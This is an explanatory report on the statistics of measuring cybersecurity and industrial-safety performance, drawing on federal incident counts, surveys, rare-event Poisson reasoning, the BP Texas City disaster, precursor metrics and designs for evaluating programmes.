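About 98% of the 2023 incidents were negligible or minor, two categories for events highly unlikely to harm the public. The growth in the total came entirely from the minor ones. Low- and medium-priority incidents together fell by 23%, from 492 to 379, but medium-priority and major incidents both rose. The medium-priority and major counts are so small that chance affects them greatly. OMB concludes that the severity data cannot show whether overall risk rose or fell, and the headline total cannot show this either.

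Better labelling can also make a method of attack appear to grow faster than it did. Reported phishing incidents, in which attackers use deceptive emails, doubled from 3,011 to 6,198. But agencies also became better at labelling incidents, and the share with an unknown or other cause fell from 38% to 18%. Some of the new phishing cases would probably have gone into that category a year earlier. If the unlabelled incidents had the same mix of causes as the labelled ones, phishing rose by about 55%, which is still a large increase but roughly half the published one.

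### Freezing definitions and running two counts

The simplest way to keep counts comparable is to keep the definition the same. The organisation writes down what counts as an incident, who decides, and when the year begins and ends, and applies the same text every year. It should also record minor rules that can affect the count. Federal agencies, for example, must report any event they have investigated for 72 hours without establishing its cause. A team that works faster clears more false alarms within that time, so it reports fewer incidents even if it hasn't prevented any.

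If a definition has become useless and has to change, the organisation should count under both the old and new definitions for at least a year. Suppose it counts 500 incidents that year under the old definition and 650 under the new one, which is 1.3 times as many. If it counts 620 under the new definition the year after, the equivalent under the old one is about 477, a fall of 5%. Comparing 620 with the old 500 would instead show a rise of 24%.

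The conversion works only while the mix of incidents stays similar. If the new definition adds phishing attempts and phishing then surges, the factor of 1.3 no longer holds. Counting under both definitions for a second year would reveal the problem. Keeping the raw records is even better, because analysts can then apply the new definition to past years.

CISA made a change of this kind on 9 November 2026, when it introduced a more detailed incident reporting form, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). The form asks whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, and describes attackers' methods using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of such methods. The answers should make it easier to recognise when two reports concern the same campaign. But the new categories will be hard to compare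 with earlier ones unless CISA also sorts a sample of new reports under the old scheme.

Corrections need the same treatment. OMB marked its revised 2022 total as a correction in a footnote. A table of the old and new figures, with the reason for the difference, would have let readers judge whether earlier years needed correcting too.

### Asking victims directly

A survey can count incidents that victims never reported to the authorities. Researchers ask a sample of organisations whether they had an incident and scale up the answers. The estimate then does not depend on the reporting rate, provided that victims who did not tell the authorities are willing to tell an interviewer. Criminologists have long used such surveys to check police figures.

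The UK surveys businesses and charities about cyber security breaches every year. Interviews for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which the science ministry (DSIT) commissioned with the Home Office, ran from August to December 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Cyber security breaches affecting UK businesses* reports that 43% of businesses, or about 612,000, had experienced a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The figure for charities was 28%. The business figure was 50% in the 2023/2024 edition and 43% in the following one.

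The drop from 50% to 43% came mostly from small and very small firms, fewer of which mentioned phishing, according to TechRound. Medium and large firms changed little. Small firms may have received fewer deceptive emails or recognised fewer of them. A survey can't show which, because respondents can only describe what they noticed.

The stability among larger firms doesn't settle whether their security improved, because the headline figure counts firms with at least one incident. A large company that goes from 1,000 phishing emails a year to 100 is still counted, while a shop that goes from two to none is not. This type of measure therefore barely changes with improvement where attacks are common. The number of incidents per firm would change, as would the hours or money each firm lost.

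Breakdowns by type of attack are more informative, but readers need to know the denominator. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that ransomware fell from 3% in the previous two editions to 1% in the latest. That would be about 14,000 firms if it means 1% of all businesses, but about 6,000 if it means 1% of those with a breach.

The survey's timing can also make it harder to use as a baseline. Respondents report on the previous 12 months, so the 2025/2026 edition includes incidents from as early as August 2024 and would largely miss the effect of a policy that began in late 2025. DSIT also began labelling editions with two years instead of one this year, so the edition once known as 2025 corresponds to 2024/2025. DSIT's technical report reprints the questionnaire, so outsiders can check whether answers changed after the wording did.

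### Planting incidents to estimate the detection rate

Surveys leave out incidents that victims did not notice. An organisation can estimate the share that goes unnoticed by having testers harmlessly imitate real attacks without warning the defenders, then comparing the testers' actions with what the defenders recorded.

Suppose testers plant 50 incidents over a year and the defenders notice 20, a detection rate of about 40%. If the defenders also recorded 120 real incidents, the true number was probably around 300, since 120 is 40% of 300. With only 50 planted incidents, chance alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 220 to 435. Repeating the exercise each year with the same mix of attacks shows whether detection is improving, and analysts can then adjust the incident counts for changes in the detection rate.

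This works only if the planted incidents resemble the real ones. Testers tend to use methods they know, and a patient foreign intelligence service may be much harder to spot. In that case the true detection rate is lower than 40% and the true number of incidents is higher than 300. The estimate also fails if the defenders learn about the test and pay unusual attention that month.

Federal agencies already do some of this work through red-team tests, but the scorecard records only that the tests took place. If each team also reported how many of its intrusions the defenders noticed and how long detection took, the scorecard could include an estimate of the detection rate. The results would cover only the tested systems, which might not be typical.

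An organisation that cannot afford to plant test incidents can at least track how much of its network it monitors. The IRS, for example, had 18% more systems sending logs to its central monitoring tool in 2026 than in 2025. If incidents were equally common on all of them, the tool would reveal 18% more incidents because it covered more systems.

### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Comparing two partial records of the same events can give a rough estimate of how many events are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

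Suppose the police have a list of 60 ransomware attacks in a region and an insurers' association has a list of 50. Twenty attacks appear on both. The police therefore know of 20 of the insurers' 50, or 40%. If the police know of 40% of all attacks, their 60 cases imply a total of 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. The general formula is

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (60 × 50) ÷ 20 = 150.

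The two lists contain 90 different attacks between them, so about 60 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an attack on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Real lists rarely are. An attack that closes a hospital will probably be reported to both the police and the insurers, while a small firm that restores its own files may tell nobody. Conspicuous attacks therefore increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low.

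The error can be large. Suppose the region actually had 300 attacks, 30 of them conspicuous and 270 quiet. The police know of 24 conspicuous attacks and 36 quiet ones, and the insurers know of 20 and 30. If the lists are independent within each group, they overlap on 16 conspicuous attacks and 4 quiet ones. The totals are again 60, 50 and 20, and the formula again gives 150, half the true number. Applying it to each group separately gives the correct numbers, 30 and 270. Analysts should therefore split the lists by size of victim or severity before combining them, although the estimate for quiet attacks then depends on an overlap of only four.

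Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the formula's total too high. This happens when victims who report to one agency don't have to report to another, or when records of the same incident aren't matched. If the police record the name of a hospital and the insurers record the name of the company that owns it, a clerk may count one attack as two. With an overlap of 10 instead of 20, the estimate doubles to 300.

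Neither list can include an attack that its victim never noticed. The method estimates only how many incidents could have reached each list, so planted tests are still needed for the rest.

### Why loss estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand

Estimates of cyber losses can be hard to compare even when they are all in dollars. Estimates of what cyber incidents cost in 2022 run from about $5 billion to $8.4 trillion. The highest is nearly 1,700 times the lowest, so the difference must come from what the estimates include and how they were calculated.

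The top figure covers cybercrime worldwide. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025) traces it to Anne Neuberger, then a US deputy national security adviser, who drew on data from the International Monetary Fund and the FBI. She expected the annual cost to pass $23 trillion in 2027. The 2022 figure would be about a twelfth of the world's economic output.

Estimates of cybercrime losses vary partly because they cover different things. When criminals lock a hospital's files, the hospital may pay a ransom of $1 million, lose $4 million in cancelled operations and spend $10 million rebuilding its network. A tally of ransoms would count only the $1 million, while a full account of the hospital's costs would come to $15 million. Neither would include the harm to patients whose treatment was delayed. Some estimates cover one country and others the world, and some, like the Treasury's ransomware figure,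 cover a single type of crime.

The rest comes from how analysts estimate missing losses. Scott points to incidents that nobody notices, indirect costs that are hard to trace, and victims who keep quiet. Adding up only reported losses effectively treats all of these as zero. Including them requires extrapolation, which can let a few survey answers dominate the result. If a survey of 1,000 firms stands for a million, each respondent represents 1,000 firms. One respondent with a $100 million loss therefore adds $100 billion to the national total, even if no other firm had a similar loss.

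These differences can determine whether a programme appears worth funding. A worldwide programme that cost $50 billion a year and halved the losses would save $4.2 trillion on the high estimate, but only $2.5 billion on the low one, far less than it cost. Scott argues that policymakers cannot judge whether a policy has worked without an agreed baseline for harm, and the spread of estimates supports this.

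A series that counts only some cases can still be useful for tracking change. If an agency adds up ransom payments the same way every year, from sources that cover a steady share of victims, the total can show whether payments are rising or falling even though it is far too low. Comparing one organisation's estimate for 2022 with another's for 2026 would not reliably show this.

### Mandatory incident reporting in the United States

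The US government is about to collect much more incident data. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs CISA to require reports from organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and finance. One of its purposes is to let CISA analyse reports across sectors and identify trends, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

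The requirement is not yet in force. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). It missed a third date in September and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk reported that the rule was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

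The proposed CIRCIA rule would require organisations to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The final version may be narrower. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes commenters' complaints that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of low-impact incidents. CISA gathered more views at town halls in June, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats those meetings as a possible guide to what CISA will change.

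The rule should raise the reporting rate among the organisations it covers, since CISA will be able to issue subpoenas and go to court. It won't raise the detection rate much, because a company cannot report an intrusion it has missed. Most small businesses would be exempt, so the data will include little about them. Companies that already report to another agency could also be exempt if that agency has an agreement to share information with CISA. Whether CISA includes those reports in its totals will affect both the count and any comparison of the two agencies' lists.

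CIRCIA will probably capture only some losses. The proposal covers ransom payments, a direct cost, even when the attack itself is too small to report. Most other costs are unknown after 72 hours, when a company may still be working out which machines the attackers reached. The proposal requires later reports as new information emerges, and CISA could use these to ask for the total cost and the hours of lost service. Scott wants consistent, updated measures of impact both in CIRCIA reports and in the incident disclosures that listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. He also wants a single federal office to combine and publish the results. Nobody outside government can know how much of this the final rule will include until it appears.

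The rule's first totals will be a new baseline, whatever the rule requires. They will be much higher than the number of voluntary reports CISA receives today, but that increase will show only that reporting has become compulsory. Totals may rise again in the second year as companies learn what they have to report. If the rule takes effect in early 2027 and CISA keeps its definitions unchanged, two full years of reports can first be compared in early 2029.

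## Judging change when serious incidents are rare

A small incident count can be almost useless for judging progress, even if its definition and reporting rate stay the same. The most serious incidents are usually the rarest, so this problem affects the figures people care about most.

Suppose a ministry has four major incidents in one year, launches a security programme, and has two the next year. The programme was meant to lower the underlying rate, which is the yearly average that would emerge if conditions stayed the same for a very long time. The minister can truthfully announce that major incidents have halved even if that rate has not changed.

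### From four incidents to two

Statisticians usually describe rare events with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is λ events a year, the chance of exactly k events in a given year is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to a company that averages one injury per period. The company will have no injuries in 37% of periods, one in 37%, two in 18% and three or more in 8%. Some periods will look excellent and others alarming, although nothing about the company has changed.

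If the ministry's incident rate did not change, each of the six incidents was as likely to happen in the second year as in the first. Six incidents can fall across the two years in 64 equally likely ways. In 22 of them, two or fewer incidents fall in the second year (one way with none, six with one, 15 with two). So if the programme achieved nothing, a split at least this favourable would still occur 34% of the time. Even a fall from four incidents to zero would happen by luck one time in 16, or about 6%.

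The 34% is not the probability that the programme failed. To judge whether it failed, it helps to compare how likely the result would be if the programme had worked and if it had not. If the programme halved the incident rate, the chance that exactly two of the six incidents would fall in the second year is 33%. If it had no effect, the chance is 23%. The result is therefore about 1.4 times as likely if the programme halved the rate as if it did nothing, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of whether the programme worked.

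### How many incidents a fair test needs

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a change that really happened. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of announcing a change, up or down, when there was none. For two periods of equal length, the number of incidents they need in the first period is roughly

3.92 ÷ (1 − √r)²,

where r is the new rate as a fraction of the old one. The 3.92 comes from the two chosen risks. The square root appears because the square root of a Poisson count varies by about the same amount whether the count is large or small, which makes counts of different sizes easy to compare.

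| Real fall in the rate | Incidents needed before | Incidents expected after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 352 | 282 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 75% | 16 | 4 |

At four incidents a year, the ministry would need more than 11 years of data from before the programme and another 11 from after it to reliably detect a halving of the incident rate. By then its software, staff and attackers would all have changed. Because so much data is needed, an auditor who finds no significant fall after two years has not shown that the programme failed.

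Pooling incidents across organisations can give an answer sooner. Ten ministries with four incidents each a year would have 40 between them, enough to test whether incidents had halved with a little over a year of data both before and after the change. But the result would describe only the average across the ten, and one ministry might have got worse while the others improved.

### The federal count of major incidents

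The same test applies to the rise in OMB's count of major incidents, from three in fiscal 2022 to 11 in 2023. If the rate had stayed the same, 11 or more of the 14 incidents would fall in the second year about 2.9% of the time. Nobody had predicted a rise, and an equally large fall would have seemed just as striking, so the fairer figure is double that, or 5.7%. Taken at face value, this is fairly good evidence that major incidents became more frequent.

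It is weaker than it first appears because the 11 incidents were not independent. One was the tax agency's second release of the same forms. In two others, at the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Energy, attackers exploited previously unknown flaws in file-transfer software, possibly the same flaw. Leaving out the repeat and counting that pair as one event reduces the 11 to nine. The chance of a split at least as uneven as three against nine, in either direction, is about 15%.

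Clusters like this are common in cybersecurity because a single flaw can let attackers into many organisations in the same week. Counts then vary more than the Poisson model predicts. If incidents always came in pairs, an evaluator would need about 92 incidents before and 46 after to detect a halving, twice as many as under the Poisson model.

The number of major incidents also depends on judgement, because agencies decide for themselves which incidents qualify. According to GAO, an incident is major if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security or public confidence, or if it exposes personal information whose misuse would be likely to cause such harm. Two borderline decisions would hardly change a count of 30,000, but they could have raised the 2022 count of major incidents from three to five.

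### When nothing has happened

An organisation with no major incidents has even less evidence to work with, but its record still sets an upper limit on the rate. Suppose a system has run 1,000 times without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of that record would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make the record even less likely. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is no more than about 0.3%.

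The shortcut, known as the rule of three, puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ n after n trials with no events. It also works for time, so five years without a major incident are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 a year, or more than one every two years. An organisation that averages one major incident a decade has a 61% chance of getting through any given five years without one.

Under the rule, showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without a failure, so a clean record alone cannot show that a catastrophic AI failure is very unlikely. The trials must also resemble the conditions the system will meet later. A thousand days without an incident are weak evidence of how a system will hold up once a capable attacker targets it.

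### When one loss outweighs all the others

Serious incidents also vary widely in size. OMB gives the number of people affected, or possibly affected, for seven of the 11 major incidents in 2023. The numbers range from 34,000, at the Department of Energy, to more than 2.8 million, in the ransomware attack on the health department contractor. The median was about 256,000 and the total was roughly six million. Two incidents at the health department accounted for 78% of that total.

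Preventing the four smallest of the seven incidents would have cut the number of incidents by more than half but the number of people affected by only 11%. Preventing only the largest would have cut the number of people affected by 47%.

Statisticians call losses of this kind *heavy-tailed*. Very large losses are rare, but common enough to dominate the total. In a simple version, the Pareto model, the chance that a loss exceeds some amount x is (m ÷ x)^a, where m is the smallest possible loss and a sets how quickly that chance falls as x grows. If m = $100,000 and a = 1.2, values chosen only for illustration, half of all incidents cost less than about $178,000, but the long-run average is $600,000. The costliest 1% of incidents account for 46% of all the money lost.

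An organisation with 50 such incidents a year would usually see an average well below $600,000, because the giant losses that raise the average haven't happened yet. Its managers could report falling or stable costs for years, and then one bad year would cost more than all the previous ones combined, even though the danger had stayed the same throughout.

The best summary to use depends on the decision. The median describes an ordinary incident, so it helps someone deciding how many people to hire for routine clean-up. Disasters hardly change it, so it is stable but useless for judging whether they have become less likely. The total shows what the year's incidents cost, which an organisation has to be able to pay, but a single event can double it. A regulator worried about catastrophe would do better to estimate the chance that a year's worst loss exceeds some threshold, such as $10 million.

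In the example, one incident in 250 costs more than $10 million, so a year with 50 incidents has about an 18% chance of at least one that large. This probability is the right quantity to watch, but such incidents happen only once every five years on average. Detecting that the probability had halved would take about 230 years of data from before the change. A single organisation has too few serious incidents for any summary statistic to solve this problem.

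### The injury rate in construction

Industrial safety managers have dealt with the rarity of serious incidents for much longer than security managers, and for decades many of them relied on a measure that also counts less serious injuries. The total recordable incident rate, or TRIR, is the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal job, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. Since 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, a rate of 1.4 means about 1.4 cases a year per 100 full-time employees. Companies use the rate to choose contractors and assess managers, often quoting it to two decimal places.

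Hallowell and colleagues tested whether the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) deserves the trust placed in it. Several of them had used it as a measure of success in earlier research. Ten construction companies gave them 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked. The researchers calculated how precise the rate is under the Poisson model, then checked how well statistical models built from each company's history predicted its later rates.

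In one invented example, a firm has seven injuries in 980,000 hours of work, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and another has 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8. The gap could easily be luck. The plausible range for the first firm's true rate is 0.69 to 2.95, which covers much of the second firm's range of 0.54 to 1.19. If both firms were equally safe, the first would still have seven or more of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a company would need about 300 million hours of work.

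The study's best-known result is that TRIR is "96-98% random". This means that the researchers' best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, not that chance accounts for 96–98% of the variation. A prediction can fail because of luck, but also because safety changed for reasons the model left out. The calculations on precision are more convincing because they follow from the size of the counts and don't depend on the model's quality. The researchers also found that past rates became reasonably predictive only with at least 100 months of data, so the rate does carry some information, but it accumulates far too slowly for an annual review.

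The reported dataset size of 3.26 trillion worker-hours is almost certainly a mistake. To reach it over 15 years, the ten companies would have needed about 109 million full-time workers between them. A figure of 3.26 billion would imply about 109,000 workers, which is believable.

Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, and concluded that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons. That is plausible, but deaths are rare even in construction, and a test with few deaths could miss a real link, just as a two-year comparison can miss a real halving. Still, the finding means that anyone who treats a falling injury rate as a sign that fatal accidents are becoming less likely needs evidence for that link.

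### Texas City

BP, the British oil company, made that assumption at its refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack that was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the top of the stack and caught fire. The explosions injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them in or near contractors' trailers that BP had parked close to the unit.

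The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident. Its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) recounts that in July 2004 the refinery's managers presented a "best ever" recordable injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. A contractor had died in a fall at the site two months earlier, but a death counts the same in that rate as a cut that needs stitches. Six days before the explosion, the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

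Incidents in which material escaped from pipes or vessels, however, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52%. These counts are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If leaks were independent and their underlying rate had not changed, a rise of that size would happen by chance far less than once in a million times. Even if leaks came in clusters of five, the probability would be under 1%. Better reporting might explain part of the rise, but the condition of the equipment was also getting worse. In 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for the share of time its machinery was fit to run.

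In August 2004 the site's process safety manager told managers that Texas City had lost $136 million to process accidents so far that year, more than 90% of the total for all BP refineries. Its share over five years was 45%, which shows how much a few large events can distort a single year's figures. The manager also warned that such accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees that winter found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts.

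BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) to examine how it managed safety at its five US refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had improved personal safety and taken this as evidence about process safety. The panel added that after years without a process accident, people can become complacent and let safeguards decay. If so, a clean record is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests, because that rule assumes constant risk.

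The federal workplace safety regulator had made a similar mistake. It chose sites to inspect largely by their injury rates, the CSB's lead investigator said in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The regulator had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite a history of fatal accidents there.

### Counting precursors

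A *precursor* is a less serious event that could have become a disaster, such as a leak that does not catch fire. After Texas City, the CSB asked the industry to agree on standard measures of process safety. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes the resulting standard, API 754, which the American Petroleum Institute published in 2010 and last revised in 2021.

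The standard sorts events into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious releases of material, and tier 2 smaller ones. Tier 3 covers near-releases, such as when a safety valve had to open, and tier 4 covers the upkeep of safeguards, such as whether inspections are overdue. Companies can report tiers 1 and 2 publicly and compare them nationally, while tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside each plant. The 2021 edition also requires companies to weight releases by severity, so that a rise in minor ones cannot hide a fall in dangerous ones, or the reverse.

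The statistical case for tracking precursors, such as leaks, is strong. A refinery with 400 leaks a year can detect a 20% fall in leaks by comparing one year with the next. If the same refinery has one deadly explosion every 20 years, it would need about 900 years of data from before the change to detect even a halving of the explosion rate.

But a precise measurement of leaks is useful only if fewer leaks mean fewer explosions. Suppose a plant has 570 small leaks a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an explosion, and 30 large ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. A programme that halved the small leaks would cut total leaks by almost half but the risk of an explosion by only 8%. One that halved the large leaks would cut the total by only 2.5% but the risk by 42%. A manager who judged the programmes by total leaks would therefore choose the one that reduces the risk less.

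Leaks are better precursors of refinery fires than recordable injuries are, because a fire needs escaped fuel, whereas a worker can slip on a staircase without any fault in the pipes. Texas City fits this account but is weak evidence for it, since investigators studied the refinery because it exploded. Other refineries may have had just as many leaks and no disaster. A proper test would follow many plants for years and check whether those with more tier 3 and tier 4 events later had more tier 1 events. The industry's adoption of the standard does not show that they would. The construction researchers have also moved toward measures tied more closely to serious accidents. CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, a list of publications from their research alliance, includes work on checking the controls around high-energy hazards.

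Security teams can roughly check a popular precursor, such as overdue software fixes, by comparing it with the causes of past serious incidents. Of the 11 major incidents that OMB describes for 2023, one clearly began with an overdue fix, when attackers used an unrepaired critical flaw to reach data on 237,000 people at the Department of Transportation. Three were ransomware attacks, and OMB does not say how they began. Faster repairs would not have stopped the other seven. Three exploited flaws that were unknown at the time, two were agencies' own errors, one began with a deceptive email, and in one an employee sent records to a personal account.

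An agency that tracked only overdue fixes would therefore have had no warning of most of these incidents, and would need other precursors for the other causes. At the Department of the Interior, for example, a developer changed a security policy and opened the records of about 147,000 people to staff who should not have seen them. Investigators found that nobody had reassessed the privacy risks after recent changes to the system. An agency can easily count the system changes that go live without such a review, and can do so early enough to act.

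## Testing whether a programme caused an improvement

An organisation may have enough incidents to be confident that its incident rate has fallen and still not know why. To credit a programme with the fall, evaluators have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. They cannot observe this, so they approximate it using the organisation's own past, for example, or other organisations that did not take part. How far to trust the result depends mostly on how close that approximation is.

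### Before and after

The simplest design compares a measure before and after the programme. It assumes that nothing else changed the measure in the meantime.

One of the best-known results in hospital safety comes from a study with this design. Many intensive care patients have a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria that enter through it can cause deadly blood infections. Staff in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, adopted a set of precautions to prevent these infections. According to *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006), the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months. Such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but hospitals outside the programme may have been improving too.

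Programmes often start after a bad year, and this timing alone can make them look successful. If an agency averages four incidents a year and launches a programme after a year with eight, it should expect the number to halve even if the programme does nothing.

The comparison also fails if the test changes. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and count who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report that at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about holiday policy. If a security team there sent the holiday message in January and the password message in December, clicks would fall by 94% even if staff had learned nothing.

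Good baselines don't remove this problem. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) sent a first round of fake emails in January 2024, before any training, and continued until December. No one received the same message twice. This kept people from recognising a message, but each person's later results therefore came from different messages than their baseline did.

### Comparing participants with everyone else

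Comparing participants with people or organisations outside the programme removes the effect of anything that changed for everybody. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have had the same results without the programme, which is usually untrue if participants chose to join or were selected because they were at risk.

Phishing training shows how badly a test of a programme's effect can go wrong. In *embedded training*, anyone who clicks on a fake phishing email lands on a page of advice. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 such campaigns among 19,341 staff at a large research university. Of the staff who clicked on one email, and so reached the advice page, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not clicked on the first.

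The trained group had twice the risk of the untrained group, a gap of 10.8 points, but it consisted entirely of people who had just fallen for a trick. After adjusting for each person's history and for lasting differences between people, the researchers attributed only 1.4 to 7.1 points of the gap to the click and the advice page together. They could not separate the two effects because everyone who clicked got a page.

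### Insurance claims and security controls

The same difficulty affects most of the evidence about which security measures work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) covers 18 studies that linked security controls to incidents at real organisations, 11 of them from industry. None was a randomised trial. The most consistent finding was that organisations had fewer incidents if they exposed less of their network to outsiders and installed software fixes quickly.

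Insurers produced much of this evidence. Their data have an advantage because a claim normally means a firm has lost something. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims and gave each control a "signal strength". This value comes from a correlation, although StrategicRisk's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective* describes a high value as a greater impact on the likelihood of an incident. Hardening, which means locking down how systems are configured, scored 5.58, and multifactor authentication came last of eleven controls with 1.44.

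That last result is odd, because a study of Microsoft accounts found that multifactor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may roll it out inconsistently, or that the broker's clients face more capable attackers. Risk Academy's *Incident response, MFA, and EDR rank as top controls* describes a later Marsh McLennan study that placed multifactor authentication among the best controls. Because the ranking can change this much between studies, it is a weak basis for a security budget.

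A simple example shows how much selection can distort such rankings. Suppose 1,000 firms are careful and 1,000 are careless, and each year 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones make a claim. If 800 careful firms and 200 careless ones buy a security product that has no effect, the 1,000 buyers will make 36 claims and the 1,000 non-buyers 84. The product appears to cut claims by more than half, and its ratio of 2.3 non-buyer claims to each buyer claim would have put it third on Marsh McLennan's list.

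Comparing careful buyers only with careful non-buyers would show that the product does nothing. Insurers can't observe carefulness directly, but they can adjust for things they observe, such as revenue and industry. Marsh McLennan's study tested each control separately, without adjusting for these factors.

One way to detect confounding is to look for effects that a control could not plausibly have. Among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with multifactor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. But multifactor authentication doesn't help victims restore locked files. Woods and Seymour argue that a more likely explanation is that organisations that adopt it are better run in general and therefore recover more easily.

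The evidence they found on the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is weaker still. The scheme sets out basic protections, which firms must have to win certain government contracts. In 2019 researchers invented four company networks and picked 200 known software flaws, of which 137 could have affected those networks. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. But the researchers assumed that firms install fixes promptly, and many do not. They also chose the flaws at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that suit them and never use about 95% of those on record.

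Comparing the insurance claims of certified and uncertified firms would use data from real attacks, but it would be subject to selection bias, since firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with. A fairer test would follow firms that got certified only because a contract required it and compare them with similar firms whose contracts did not.

Woods and Seymour defend acting on correlations when technical knowledge supports them. That is reasonable for software fixes, because it is well understood how an unrepaired flaw lets attackers in. But they also conclude that rules mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, and studies too weak to show that a control works can't show that requiring it would fail.

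### Difference in differences

Evaluators can combine the two previous designs by measuring how much participants changed and subtracting how much everyone else changed. Suppose breaches per 100 organisations fall from 10 to 8 among members of a programme, and from 10 to 7 among non-members. The programme's managers could announce a 20% reduction. The estimated effect, however, is

(8 − 10) − (7 − 10) = −2 + 3 = +1.

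The programme appeared to prevent two breaches per 100 organisations, but members had one more per 100 than they would have had if they had followed the same trend as everyone else.

Unlike a plain comparison, this design works even when the groups start at different levels. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Evaluators can check this assumption with data from earlier years. If members' breaches had been falling more slowly than non-members' for three years before the programme began, the loss of one probably reflects that older trend.

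The result also depends on each group noticing and reporting a constant share of its breaches, and security programmes often change that share for their members. Suppose both groups initially had 20 breaches per 100 organisations and reported half of them. If the programme raised its members' share to two-thirds, their 8 reported breaches represent 12 real ones, while the outsiders' 7 still represent 14. Real breaches fell by eight among members and by six among outsiders, so the programme prevented two breaches per 100 organisations.

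Random variation matters more here than in a simple comparison, because the estimate combines four uncertain numbers. Even with 10,000 organisations in each group, chance could move the result by about 1.2 breaches per 100 in either direction, which is more than the estimated effect.

### Interrupted time series

If there is no comparison group, for instance because a law applied to everyone on the same day, a long series of measurements can help. Evaluators fit a trend to the measurements from before the programme, extend it, and check whether the later measurements depart from it.

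Suppose an agency's monthly incidents fall by two a month, from 60 in January to 38 in December. A programme starts on 1 January the following year, and incidents fall from 36 that month to 26 in June. The monthly average has dropped by 37%, from 49 to 31, but incidents kept falling at the same rate as before, so these figures give no evidence that the programme had an effect.

This design assumes that the old trend would have continued, which is often impossible over long periods. The straight line in this example reaches zero after another 13 months. The design also fails if something else affects the results at the same time as the programme. For example, a programme that began in November 2026, when CISA changed its incident reporting form, may appear to have caused a jump or drop that was due to the new form. A second series that the form could have affected but the programme could not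 would help separate the two effects.

### Staggered rollout

In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually joins but at different times, so those still waiting serve as the comparison group. England used this design when its health service tried to repeat Michigan's success.

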